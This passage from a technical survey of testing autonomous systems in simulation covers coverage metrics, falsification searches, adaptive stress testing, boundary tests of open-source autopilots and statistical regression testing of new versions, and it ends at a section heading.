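2. The *driver* carries out the sequence in the simulator. It sends the voice signals, moves the head and hand, and waits for the robot's replies. The robot's actual control code runs throughout.
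3. The *checker* is a set of small programs, at least one for each requirement. Whenever the robot's code closes the gripper, one of them looks up where the person's hand is and records a failure if it is within 5 cm.
4. The *coverage collector* records which statements, requirements and situations the test reached.

An engineer then looks for *coverage holes*, meaning items that no test has reached, and generates more tests to fill them. More tests don't always fill a hole. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that it may also come from a bug in the robot, a badly written requirement or a test system that can't produce the necessary conditions.

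The same team ran a larger experiment in *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), comparing three ways of generating tests. They generated 100 random sequences and another 100 that always began by activating the robot. They took four more tests from a simplified model of the handover, using a model checker, which is a program that explores the possible paths through such a model. The model checker searched for a path on which, for example, the robot releases the object, and the team used the person's actions on that path as the test.

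In the 200 random and partly random tests, the simulated person never did everything required for the robot to let go. The four model-based tests triggered every checker. In one of them, the robot hit the person while its hand was moving faster than the 250 mm/s limit, although nobody had designed the test to produce that.

These results favour model-based tests, but in 2 of the first 100 random tests the robot violated a safety requirement by closing its gripper when the person's hand was too close. The four model-based tests all passed that requirement, so a tester who ran only those would have had 100% requirements coverage and missed the violation.

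Araiza-Illan and colleagues also listed 33 situations by combining 11 things the person might do with three things the robot might do. Correct code should make 13 of these impossible, for example by never releasing an object that the person isn't holding. A set of 100 random tests reached 7 of the other 20. The model-based tests reached 18, missing the two in which the person never gets past the first steps of the handover. Together, the random and model-based tests reached all 20, or 61% of the full list, and a higher percentage would have meant that the code was faulty.

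Writing the simplified model takes skill and time. In a later talk, *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, team member Eder described replacing the model with simulated people who have beliefs, goals and plans. A learning program took under three hours to choose the beliefs that led to the highest coverage, and the results were at least as good as the model checker's.

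### Deriving the list from a rule

Saha and colleagues' STADA system starts from a rule in temporal logic and uses the rule's condition to work out which scenarios would test it. Most traffic rules have a condition and a duty, as in "if the car is overtaking a bicycle, it must keep a safe distance".

It begins by listing every way the condition can come true. Take a rule that applies from the moment the car starts following another vehicle too closely. The car is following too closely when three statements are true: it is near the other vehicle, in the same lane and behind it. Just before that moment, at least one of the three must be false, which leaves 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations, of which four are physically possible. In one, the car is already behind the other vehicle in the same lane but still far enough away. In another, it is close behind but in the next lane.

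For each possibility, STADA places the vehicles on the map and plans routes that should make the condition come true. It chooses routes that differ as much as possible from those it already has. During the run, it slows the other vehicles when they are ahead of the car and speeds them up when they are behind, so that all the vehicles stay close enough to interact. A program then checks the trace to see whether the condition came true.

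Saha and colleagues tried this on rules derived from Virginia's traffic law, with two driving agents and 80 runs for each. They compared STADA with placing the same number of vehicles at random, placing ten times as many, and asking GPT-4 to write the scenarios from an English description.

| Method | Feasible possibilities covered, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| STADA | 12 |
| Random placement, ten times the vehicles | 5 |
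| Random placement | 2 or 3, depending on the driving agent |
| Scenarios written by GPT-4 | 1 or 2, depending on the driving agent |

STADA exceeded the best alternative's final coverage within about a dozen runs. The comparison with GPT-4 used a 2023 version of the model, whose code compiled for only three of the eight rules, so it provides little evidence about today's language models.

STADA left some situations uncovered. One rule required two vehicles to reach a junction in the same simulation frame, which lasts a twentieth of a second, and no method achieved this. Another rule applied when the car overtakes by using the oncoming lane. STADA planned a route around the vehicle in front, but both driving agents stayed behind it. Testing cannot cover a behaviour that the agent never performs, and staying behind may have been good driving here.

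All the runs took place on one map at noon in clear weather, so a possibility can count as covered without ever having occurred at night. Saha and colleagues also measured only coverage, so their results show that STADA sets up the right situations far more often than would happen by chance, but not that it finds more faults.

### When the simulator can't be relied on to do as asked

In an ordinary simulator, a tester who asks for rain gets rain. Some newer simulators are *world models*, neural networks that generate what the car would see next, and they can ignore part of a request or produce something impossible. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore count coverage at three levels: what the tester requested, what the simulator produced, and how much of that is valid evidence. If *R* is the set of requested items and *V* the set of items backed by valid runs, then

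valid coverage = |*V* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

Suppose a tester lists 50 combinations of walking speed and stepping-out distance and requests them all. The simulator produces 40 (80%), but in 5 of those the pedestrian vanishes halfway across the road. Only the remaining 35 (70%) count as covered.

Cui and colleagues tested the idea on 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator. They classed 690 of these (57%) as artefacts, meaning events caused by the simulation itself. A car might brake hard, for instance, because the road on the map is disconnected. They then compared ways of choosing 100 events to keep as evidence:

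| Selection rule | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 |

Choosing for coverage alone was hardly better than choosing at random, and more than half of the events chosen this way were worthless artefacts. WM-Cov chose none, but its selection rule subtracts points for events already labelled as artefacts, so it was bound to avoid them. The comparison is more useful for showing how much artefacts harm selection when nobody labels them.

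A second experiment used a real world model and two driving programs. Of 360 requested runs, 304 were complete and 56 were partial. Longer runs failed more often. One driving program completed 84 of its 90 five-second runs but only 58 of its 90 runs of 7.5 seconds. In one batch of 15 runs, it never responded. A tester who counted requests would have recorded those 15 runs as covered, and perhaps also as free of driving errors, since nothing drove the car.

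### Rules for language-model agents

For an agent that screens bank transactions, coverage can be measured against the laws it must follow instead of stepping-out distances. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) compiled 125 legal requirements for banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology in the United States and Vietnam. *Regulatory coverage* is the share of these requirements that at least one scenario tests.

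A language model wrote suites of 30 scenarios from four kinds of information. When the model knew only the agent's role and industry, its suites covered 41% of the requirements. Combining five invented customer types with six kinds of scenario, a common commercial approach, gave 33%. Extracts from a description of the industry's rules gave 45%, and the full description in structured form gave 48%. Only the gap between 48% and 33% was statistically reliable, so organising the rules carefully may add little over pasting in extracts.

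The best figure is about half of the 95% that Tuan and Sanyal would require before certifying an agent. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, and the same author wrote both the structured description and the checklist, which could favour the platform's method. The study also used a language model to decide whether each scenario tested each requirement.

### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

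People care about coverage because they expect a campaign that covers more to find more faults. To check this, researchers often plant faults so that they know which ones are there. In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the tester first runs 100 simulations without planted faults and records the failures, since some collisions are unavoidable. The tester then repeats the same 100 simulations with the faults added and attributes only the extra failures to them.

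Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, planted faults in a simple driving program and compared tests designed for situation coverage with random tests. The coverage tests performed only very slightly better. Hawkins and Alexander expect a larger benefit with mature software. Their experiment doesn't test this, but it is plausible because a crude program fails in so many situations that random tests soon find failures.

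Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults in the instructions of their language-model agents. The suites with the highest regulatory coverage (48%) caught 40% of the faults, the lowest share among the four groups of suites, while those with the lowest coverage (33%) caught 53%. With so few faults, the difference could be due to chance, and the pattern did not hold when other models wrote the scenarios. Still, these results give no evidence that the extra coverage helped.

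The largest body of evidence concerns neuron coverage. Differences in test suite size can mislead these studies, because a suite of 1,000 tests will usually have both higher coverage and more failures than a suite of 100, even if coverage itself contributes nothing. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) kept size constant by building 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The sets differed in their share of *adversarial* images, which are altered slightly to fool the network. If coverage tracked the power to expose errors, sets with more of these images should have had higher coverage. For one advanced criterion, the rank correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have *lower* coverage. Five other criteria showed no clear positive correlation either.

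Other studies reached similar conclusions, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined several criteria. One of them, which measures how much the test inputs differ from the training data, correlated positively with faults in only 3 of 30 configurations.

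One result favours coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that coverage-driven test generation was less effective than methods that use the network's own gradients to find damaging changes to an input. But retraining networks on the inputs from the gradient methods did not remove the defects that the coverage-driven methods had found. The coverage-driven methods seem to have found a different kind of defect, which is a reason to use both types of method.

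The neuron-coverage studies all test networks on single inputs, and a driving agent in a closed loop may behave differently. Even so, the evidence gives little reason to think that a rise in coverage from 70% to 90% brings a proportionate gain in safety. Low coverage is easier to interpret. BERT2's random tests never ran the code that releases the object, so they could not have revealed any fault in it.

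### When do testers stop?

If higher coverage doesn't reliably mean finding more faults, it is hard to say how much coverage is enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test driving systems at nine companies in six countries. None reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient.

The companies use other means to decide when to end a campaign. Some compare results with requirements that they set beforehand. Others look at coverage and performance figures, and rely on engineering experience when these are unclear. Two described waiting until the system has driven enough miles and behaves consistently. Campaigns also end when time or money runs out. The companies keep adding scenarios from road data, but this doesn't show how much is still missing.

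Nine interviews can't represent an industry, and Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts. A company with a good method might also keep it secret. But the interviewees came from different kinds of firm, and several were senior engineers or managers, so one of them would probably have mentioned a widely used method.

Cui and colleagues propose stopping when recent runs have added almost no valid coverage or new kinds of failure, and the estimated probability of failure is precise enough. On a pool of events built for the purpose, their method stopped after 66 runs, compared with 109 when they selected for coverage alone. The tester still has to choose what counts as "almost no" and "precise enough". A campaign may also stop finding anything new because its generator keeps producing the same kind of scenario.

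### What a high figure can hide

People write the list, and whatever they leave out doesn't affect the score. If nobody thought of a child on a scooter, a campaign without one can still reach 100%. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge the same problem with their rules, since a regulation missing from the description creates a blind spot in every suite built from it. Automated search for failures can help because it may reach situations nobody listed. The simple formula also gives every item the same weight, so a pedestrian in daylight counts as much as one on an icy road at night, however often each occurs.

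Dividing a continuous quantity into bins hides differences inside each bin. Suppose a tester treats all stepping-out distances from 20 to 25 m as one item. The car, which needs about 23 m to stop from 50 km/h, passes a test at 24 m, and the item counts as covered. At 21 m the car would reach the crossing at nearly 5 m/s. Narrower bins would reveal this but also multiply the number of runs. The tester also can't know where to put the boundaries without knowing where the car begins to fail.

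A covered item may also have a weak oracle. In Araiza-Illan and colleagues' first experiment, a requirement counted as covered once its checker had started. In 2 of the 100 random tests, the checker for one requirement started but the simulation ended before it produced a verdict. Coverage of that requirement was 100%, although those two runs did not establish whether the robot met it.

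## How can a search find failures that nobody thought to test?

A search program can try scenarios that nobody put on a list. The tester gives it ranges, such as a stepping-out distance between 5 and 60 m, and the program picks values within them, using the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. This is called *falsification* because the program looks for a run that breaks the specification, which would refute the claim that the agent always meets it. The search can only combine what the simulator offers, so it will never try a child on a scooter if the simulator doesn't include one.

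### Turning a rule into a score

A verdict of pass or fail gives a search little to go on. If 500 runs pass, they all look alike, and the program can't tell which came closest to failing. The robustness score (ρ) shows this. For the crossing rule, □ (*d* > 0), it is the smallest gap between car and pedestrian during the run:

ρ = min *d*(*t*) over all times *t*

Suppose the pedestrian steps out 27 m ahead of the car. The car needs about 23 m to stop from 50 km/h, so it stops 4 m from her and ρ = 4. If she steps out at 23.5 m, ρ = 0.5. Both runs pass, but the lower score indicates that shorter distances are more dangerous, so the program tries 22 m next. The car hits her at about 3.5 m/s.

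A physical gap can't fall below zero, so this score is the same for a light touch and a full-speed collision. A rule that requires a gap of more than 1 m gives more information about bad runs. Its score is the smallest value of *d* − 1, so the same two passing runs now score 3 and −0.5, which means the car in the second run broke the new rule by half a metre.

Rules with several parts need more care. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Either kind of separation is enough, so the score at each moment is the larger of the two margins above these limits. At 700 feet horizontally and 190 feet vertically, the margins are 200 and 90, and the score is 200. If the aircraft get 40 feet closer vertically, the score doesn't change. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.4 and 0.9, so the score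 is 0.9, and the same vertical change lowers it to 0.5. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate a score in this way, and that rescaling them requires knowing their ranges in advance.

A score also helps only if it falls as the search gets nearer to a failure. In the pairwise-testing example, the car mistakes the pedestrian for a reflection, but only at 30 m, at 50 km/h and on a wet road. In neighbouring scenarios the car sees her and brakes normally, so the score does not fall as the search approaches the fault, and the search will find it only by luck.

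### Ways of searching

*Random sampling* ignores the score and draws each scenario independently. If one scenario in 10,000 leads to a failure, random sampling needs 10,000 runs on average to find a failure. It is still a useful baseline, since a more sophisticated method should at least beat it.

*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of scenarios and combines the most dangerous ones to make new ones. Suppose the car passes one run with 2 m to spare, on a dry road with the pedestrian stepping out 25 m ahead. It passes another with 1 m to spare, on a wet road with her stepping out 32 m ahead. Combining the first run's distance with the second run's wet road puts her 25 m ahead of a car that needs 31 m to stop. The program also changes some values at random so that the population doesn't become too uniform. Corso and colleagues note that these methods are not guaranteed to find the worst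 case, but can work well when there are very many inputs.

*Bayesian optimisation* suits simulators that are slow to run. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, and the model predicts the score of each untried scenario and how uncertain that prediction is. The search then picks a scenario where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high. After runs at 40 m and 27 m, with scores of 17 and 4, the model might predict a low score near 23 m, so the search would test there next. It also copes with scores that vary randomly between runs, but its usual model becomes hard to use with many parameters or many runs.

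All three methods can treat a scenario as a list of numbers fixed in advance, but the number of possible scenarios grows quickly when events unfold over time. If a pedestrian can do one of five things every half second for five seconds, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible sequences. Some programs therefore build the sequence step by step. One, the *rapidly-exploring random tree*, keeps a tree of the situations it has reached and extends it towards parts of the simulated world it has not yet visited. According to the Stanford AI Lab, this method found failures in an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The failures involved complicated movements by the car in front that ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

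### Any failure, or a likely one?

Let *x* be a sequence of disturbances, *f*(*x*) the events that follow from it, and ψ the set of events that the specification allows. Falsification looks for

any *x* such that *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ

A search for the most likely failure also needs *p*(*x*), the probability of the disturbances in the real environment. It looks for

the *x* with the highest *p*(*x*) such that *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ

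A search that only minimises the gap between car and pedestrian may soon produce a test in which the pedestrian jumps out 3 m in front of the car. No car travelling at 50 km/h could stop in that distance, so the developer learns nothing about the braking software from the collision. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) argues that failures in conditions the system commonly meets often matter more, because they are more likely to recur after deployment.

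*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* collects figures on who was to blame for the accidents that various search tools produced in driving tests. In a manual analysis of 192 accidents from the tool AV-Fuzzer, other vehicles had caused 151 (79%). When searches used reinforcement learning to control the other vehicles, between 6% and 37% of accidents, depending on the search, were not the tested car's fault. Many failures may also be near-duplicates. Another tool, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents, but only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from these only in details that should not affect how the car drives.

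Filtering collisions by blame can remove preventable ones, though. A developer who discards every unavoidable collision would also discard the one at 20 m, which a slower approach might have prevented.

A search for likely failures depends on *p*(*x*), which someone has to supply and which may be inaccurate. If the tester's data contain few running children, the search will treat them as improbable and concentrate on adults who walk. The most likely failure may also be minor, such as a scraped bumper, while a rarer one kills somebody. Finding the most likely failure also doesn't give the total probability of failure, which testers estimate with other methods, such as importance sampling.

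### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward, to find likely failures. The learner controls the disturbances and the agent under test stays fixed. At each step, the learner sees the outcome of its last disturbance and receives a reward:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent has failed | 0 |
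| Time has run out without a failure | −λ, a large penalty |
| The run is still going | log *p*(*x*ₜ \| *s*ₜ) |

Here *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability of disturbance *x*ₜ in the current state *s*ₜ. Logarithms of probabilities are zero or negative, so the learner receives a larger penalty for an unlikely disturbance than for a likely one. The logarithms for each step add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence.

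Suppose two sequences both end in a collision at the crossing. In one, the pedestrian hesitates (probability 0.1) and then walks on (0.2), for a total reward of ln 0.02 ≈ −3.9. In the other, a sensor misreads her position (0.01) and she starts to run (0.1), for a total of ln 0.001 ≈ −6.9. The learner comes to choose the first sequence over the second because its reward is higher. With λ = 10,000, a run without a failure has a lower reward than either.

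*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes an early use in aviation, testing prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the older TCAS system, which worked well but would give far more nuisance alerts as air traffic increased. The researchers searched for the most likely ways two or three aircraft could come dangerously close. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, and reported the results to the development team while the design could still change.

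The simulator included models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots, which made it hard to control every detail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the learner instead chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. The same seeds always give the same run, so the learner could repeat a promising beginning and try different continuations. Choosing seeds also let the search work without access to the simulator's internal state, which is useful when a company doesn't want to reveal how its system works.

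Researchers later applied the method to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that a learner with a deep neural network discovered failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search used for aircraft, and discovered them more efficiently. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), the learner controls how pedestrians accelerate at a crossing and how noisy the car's sensors are. Its reward includes the distance between car and pedestrian, which gives the learner some guidance before it has found a collision. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets out the method for maritime systems.

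Such a search produces a long list of accelerations and sensor errors, which doesn't explain what went wrong. Corso therefore used evolutionary search to find short temporal-logic formulas that describe disturbances leading to failure. For the crossing, a formula might describe a pedestrian who stands still for two seconds and then moves quickly. A developer can read this formula and generate new scenarios from it to check whether they fail too.

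More recent work tries to find varied failures as well as likely ones. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses many runs on an easily tested stand-in, such as a simulator, to choose a small number of tests on the real target. It corrects the stand-in's results as the target's results come in. The method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods on driving, object handling and four-legged walking. Even a doubling adds few failures if random sampling finds almost none.

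### Calculating where the hard cases are

For simple situations, a tester can calculate the hardest manageable scenario. At the crossing, a pedestrian stepping out at 23.5 m is a hard test that the car should still pass. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied this idea to four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of the Carla and LGSVL simulators.

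In one of their situations, the tested car wants to join a main road on which another car is approaching. A third vehicle stands still on the main road beyond the merging point. The tested car must either wait or accelerate into the gap. Accelerating is safe if

*x*ₐ ≥ *v*ₘₐₓ*T* + *B*(*v*ₘₐₓ)  and  *x*_f ≥ *B*(*V*)

Here *x*ₐ is the approaching car's distance from the merging point, *x*_f is the stationary vehicle's distance beyond that point, and *v*ₘₐₓ is the speed limit. The tested car takes time *T* to reach the merging point and arrives there at speed *V*. The function *B* gives the distance needed to stop from a given speed.

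For Apollo at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the calculation goes like this:

1. Apollo needs 31.7 m to stop from this speed, so the test begins 31.7 m from the merging point, where it can still choose to wait.
2. If it accelerates, it gets there in about 2 seconds. An approaching car at the 80 km/h limit covers about 44 m in that time and needs another 59.5 m to stop, so it must start at least 103.3 m away.
3. By then Apollo is doing about 17 m/s and needs 40.1 m to stop, so the stationary vehicle must be at least that far beyond the merging point.

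These figures define the hardest case in which accelerating should be safe even if the approaching car keeps to the speed limit until the last moment. Li and colleagues varied the tested car's starting speed and moved the other two vehicles between 0 and 320 m from the conflict point. They began with 40 m steps and used smaller ones wherever the autopilot switched from waiting to going. They did the same for lane changes and two kinds of junction.

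| Situation | Tests | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Merging at a yield sign | 4,687 | 781 (17%) |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 (21%) |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 (50%) |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 80 (35%) |
| Total | 14,506 | 3,962 (27%) |

The defects include collisions, software crashes, cars that stopped halfway and blocked the road, and traffic violations. Most arose near the switch from waiting to going. The LGSVL autopilot stopped inside the junction in all 53 of its traffic-light tests. Autoware had no lane-changing defects because it never changed lanes in its 381 tests.

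These percentages are a poor guide to how often the autopilots would fail on ordinary roads, since Li and colleagues deliberately concentrated on difficult cases. The software was also open source, and a commercial system might do better. But the tested car had a safe option, at least if its braking and acceleration were calculated correctly, so its failures are harder to dismiss than a collision with a pedestrian who leaps out 3 m ahead.

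### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Li and colleagues found that autopilots that pass a test at the boundary don't always pass easier ones. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian at 23.5 m might not stop for one at 40 m. Testing only at the boundary would save a lot of work, but it can miss these failures.

In one set of merging tests, Apollo started from rest with the approaching car 90 m away. When the stationary vehicle was 30 m beyond the merging point, Apollo merged safely. When it was between 35 and 85 m beyond, Apollo waited. When it was 90 m or more beyond, the extra free road should have made merging easier, but Apollo set off just as the approaching car reached the merging point and hit the side of that car.

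Sometimes the cause lies partly in the other vehicle. Starting at 15 m/s, Apollo merged when the approaching car was 65 to 85 m away but mostly waited when it was 90 to 150 m away. An autopilot also drove the approaching car. That car stopped and let Apollo go when it was closer, but had time to shift sideways within its lane and pass first when it was further away. Moving a vehicle further away therefore doesn't always make a scenario easier, because the vehicle may behave differently.

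Braking causes a similar problem. Apollo can stop from 20 m/s in 50 m, slowing to 15 m/s with 20.4 m left. But if a test *starts* at 15 m/s, Apollo needs 31.7 m. Its braking force depends on how long it has been braking, and when it starts from 20 m/s, the brakes are already on by the time it reaches 15 m/s. Passing the test from 20 m/s therefore doesn't show that the car can stop if it starts braking at any of the speeds and distances along the way.

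In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, the same team extended the tests to eight autopilots, four of which use neural networks for everything from sensor data to steering. Five of the eight, including all four neural-network systems, failed an easier case after passing a harder one. These failures made up 2% to 7% of the tests in the situations where they occurred. Some autopilots passed a test but failed it after the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map. Testers of such systems therefore have to sample scenarios that look easy as well as those at the boundary.

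### Searches guided by language models

A language model can guide a search by reading the trace of one run and proposing the next scenario. This can help in testing agents that work with text, where there may be no natural numerical measure of how close a run came to failure. If the trace shows that a customer-service agent hesitated over a refund, for example, the model might propose a customer who claims to have lost the receipt.

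Evidence from ordinary web software shows how such a search can go wrong. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) examines a system in which several language-model agents explore a website, write tests for it and correct the tests that fail. In 12% of the reports, the tests referred to parts of a page that did not exist. In one sequence, the system made 113 attempts without the coding agent producing anything that could run, and no check between the planning and coding stages caught this.

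The study recommends checking every page element before a test uses it and limiting the number of attempts. The same precautions make sense for testing autonomous agents, although websites are simpler than traffic. Without these precautions, a tester might count those 113 attempts as runs in which the search found no fault.

### When the search finds nothing

A failure that a search finds is strong evidence of a fault. The developer can replay the run, check that the oracle was right and the scenario realistic, and see what the agent did.

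A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret than one that finds a failure. The agent may be safe, or the search may have missed its failures. The Stanford AI Lab lists this among the field's open problems: how confident one can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

The better a search is at finding faults, the stronger the evidence of safety when it finds no failure. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a car's software contains a serious fault. If the search finds 90% of such faults, a search without a failure lowers this chance to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9%. If it finds only 20% of them, the chance falls only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

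Testers can estimate this detection rate by planting faults, as in the studies of coverage, and counting how many the search finds, but the planted faults need to resemble real ones. Weak brakes reduce the gap in every run, so a search guided by the robustness score will find them quickly. A tester who planted only such faults might measure a detection rate of 90%, but that rate would not apply to a fault that makes the car mistake a pedestrian for a reflection at exactly 30 m on a wet road.

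## How does a regression suite show whether a new version is worse?

After a search finds a failure and the developer fixes it, the scenario that exposed it is still useful, because a later change may bring the fault back. Developers rerun their regression suite after each change to catch any *regression*, which is the loss of something that an earlier version did correctly.

Suppose a developer retrains the car's pedestrian detector, and the car now takes 0.6 s to react instead of 0.5 s. From 50 km/h it needs 24.4 m to stop, up from about 23 m. If the pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, both versions stop in time, but the new one stops 5.6 m from her instead of 7 m. If she steps out 24 m ahead, the old version stops about a metre short of her and the new one hits her at 2.3 m/s. A suite that contained only the 30 m scenario and recorded only passes and failures would not show the change.

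### Building the suite

Past failures are the most obvious source of tests, but an exact copy of one failure is a narrow test. If the car once mistook a pedestrian for a reflection at 30 m on a wet road, a developer might retrain it until it passes that scenario but still fails at 31 m. The method in *Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns one failure into a family of related scenarios. It extracts a pattern that describes the cause of the failure and varies the scenario around that pattern. It uses evidence from each run to check that a variant fails for the same reason, since a car might hit the same pedestrian because of weak brakes. After an update, engineers can rerun the family to see whether the original fault has persisted, weakened or disappeared.

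Tests can also come from events logged in real use, such as a near miss on the road. A recorded pedestrian walks the same path whatever the car does, so the tester usually has to replace her with a simulated one who can react. Developers also add tests for behaviours that the specification requires, even if the agent has never got them wrong. For a customer-service agent, one such test might have a customer demand a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

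A *release gate* is a program that runs the suite on each new version and blocks the release if the results fall short. It can be worth running the suite even when the developer has changed nothing. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report on regression testing for language-model agents, gives the example of an agent that routes support tickets to departments. On Monday it routes 93% of them correctly. The company that supplies the underlying language model then updates the model without notice, and by Wednesday the agent routes 71% correctly.

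### Choosing tests when runs are expensive

With ordinary software, developers save time by rerunning only the tests that involve the code they changed. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of testing for robots, points out that this works only if the effects of a change stay local, and that in autonomous systems they don't. For example, retraining a network to recognise cyclists can alter how it detects pedestrians.

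Developers may still not have time to run the whole suite, because one simulated drive can take several minutes. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), which describes a contest for tools that test self-driving cars, distinguishes three ways to handle this. *Selection* picks the tests relevant to a particular change, *minimisation* permanently removes redundant tests, and *prioritisation* puts the tests in a useful order, such as likely failures first.

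In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) trained SDC-Scissor, an early test selection tool, to predict from the shape of a road whether a self-driving car would leave its lane. The roads were flat and empty, and the weather was sunny. Their best model found 80% of the tests that would fail, and 65% of the tests it selected did fail. If 100 tests in a suite would fail, a tool with these figures would select 80 of them, along with about 43 that would pass, and miss the other 20.

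Missing 20 failures may be acceptable to a developer who wants to find many faults quickly, but it is a bigger problem at a release gate, where a skipped test might be the only one that reveals a regression. The tool also performed worse when Birchler and colleagues trained it on one driving program and tried it on another. A new version is in some ways a different program, so a predictor trained on the old version may skip the tests that the new version has begun to fail. The study couldn't measure this, because neither driving program had an earlier version to compare with.

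Later tools use more complex models. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) uses a neural network designed for sequences, and *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) accounts for how the car moves as well as the shape of the road. A cautious way to use any of these tools is to run the selected tests after each small change and the whole suite before a release.

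### Why a single run can mislead

Suppose a suite has 1,000 tests, and a good version of the agent passes each of them 99% of the time. On average it fails ten, and the chance that it passes all of them in one attempt is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. A release gate that requires a perfect result would therefore block almost every good version.

Developers may rerun each failed test and accept the version if the test eventually passes. This hides real regressions. A test that used to pass every time and now fails half the time still has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

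It is better to run each version many times and compare the pass rates. If the old version passes with probability *p*₁ and the new one with probability *p*₂, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (counting errors in both directions) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Small losses are much more expensive to detect than large ones:

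| Fall in pass rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 93% to 71% | 44 |
| 95% to 80% | 72 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,300 |

### Getting more from each run

Running both versions in the same scenarios can reduce these numbers. Suppose each version drives the same 200 scenarios once. The old version fails 10 and the new one fails 20. An ordinary comparison of 95% with 90% gives a p-value of about 0.06, just short of the usual 5% threshold. But the tester can also look at the scenarios one by one:

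| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 178 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 2 | 8 |

Only the 14 scenarios where the versions had different results help tell them apart. If the versions were equally good, each of these scenarios would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1.3% of the time. This method, called McNemar's test, helps when the same scenarios tend to be hard for both versions.

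Scores also contain more information than passes and failures. Suppose the gap between the stopped car and the pedestrian varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 m. Detecting that the new version's average gap is half a metre shorter then takes about 63 runs per version, even if both versions pass every time. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares robots on more than success or failure to reduce the number of runs needed.

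The more scenarios a suite has, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If a tester compares two equally good versions separately on 50 scenarios, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which orders the p-values and sets stricter thresholds for the smallest ones. With 50 scenarios, the smallest must be at most 0.05/50 = 0.001 to count as significant, the next at most 0.05/49, and so on. The risk of any false alarm then stays below 5%, but a real loss confined to one scenario takes more runs to detect.

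### Three verdicts instead of two

A release gate with only two verdicts must pass or fail a version even if there have been too few runs to decide. AgentAssay adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". The tester sets a minimum pass rate and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the version's true pass rate. The version passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

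Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. The interval extends from about 79% to 96% after 50 runs and from 83% to 94% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs the lower end is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

AgentAssay reports a regression between two versions only if the difference is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. If the difference isn't significant, the new version passes only if there were enough runs to have a good chance of detecting a loss that matters. This prevents a developer from getting a version passed by testing it less.

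### Stopping early

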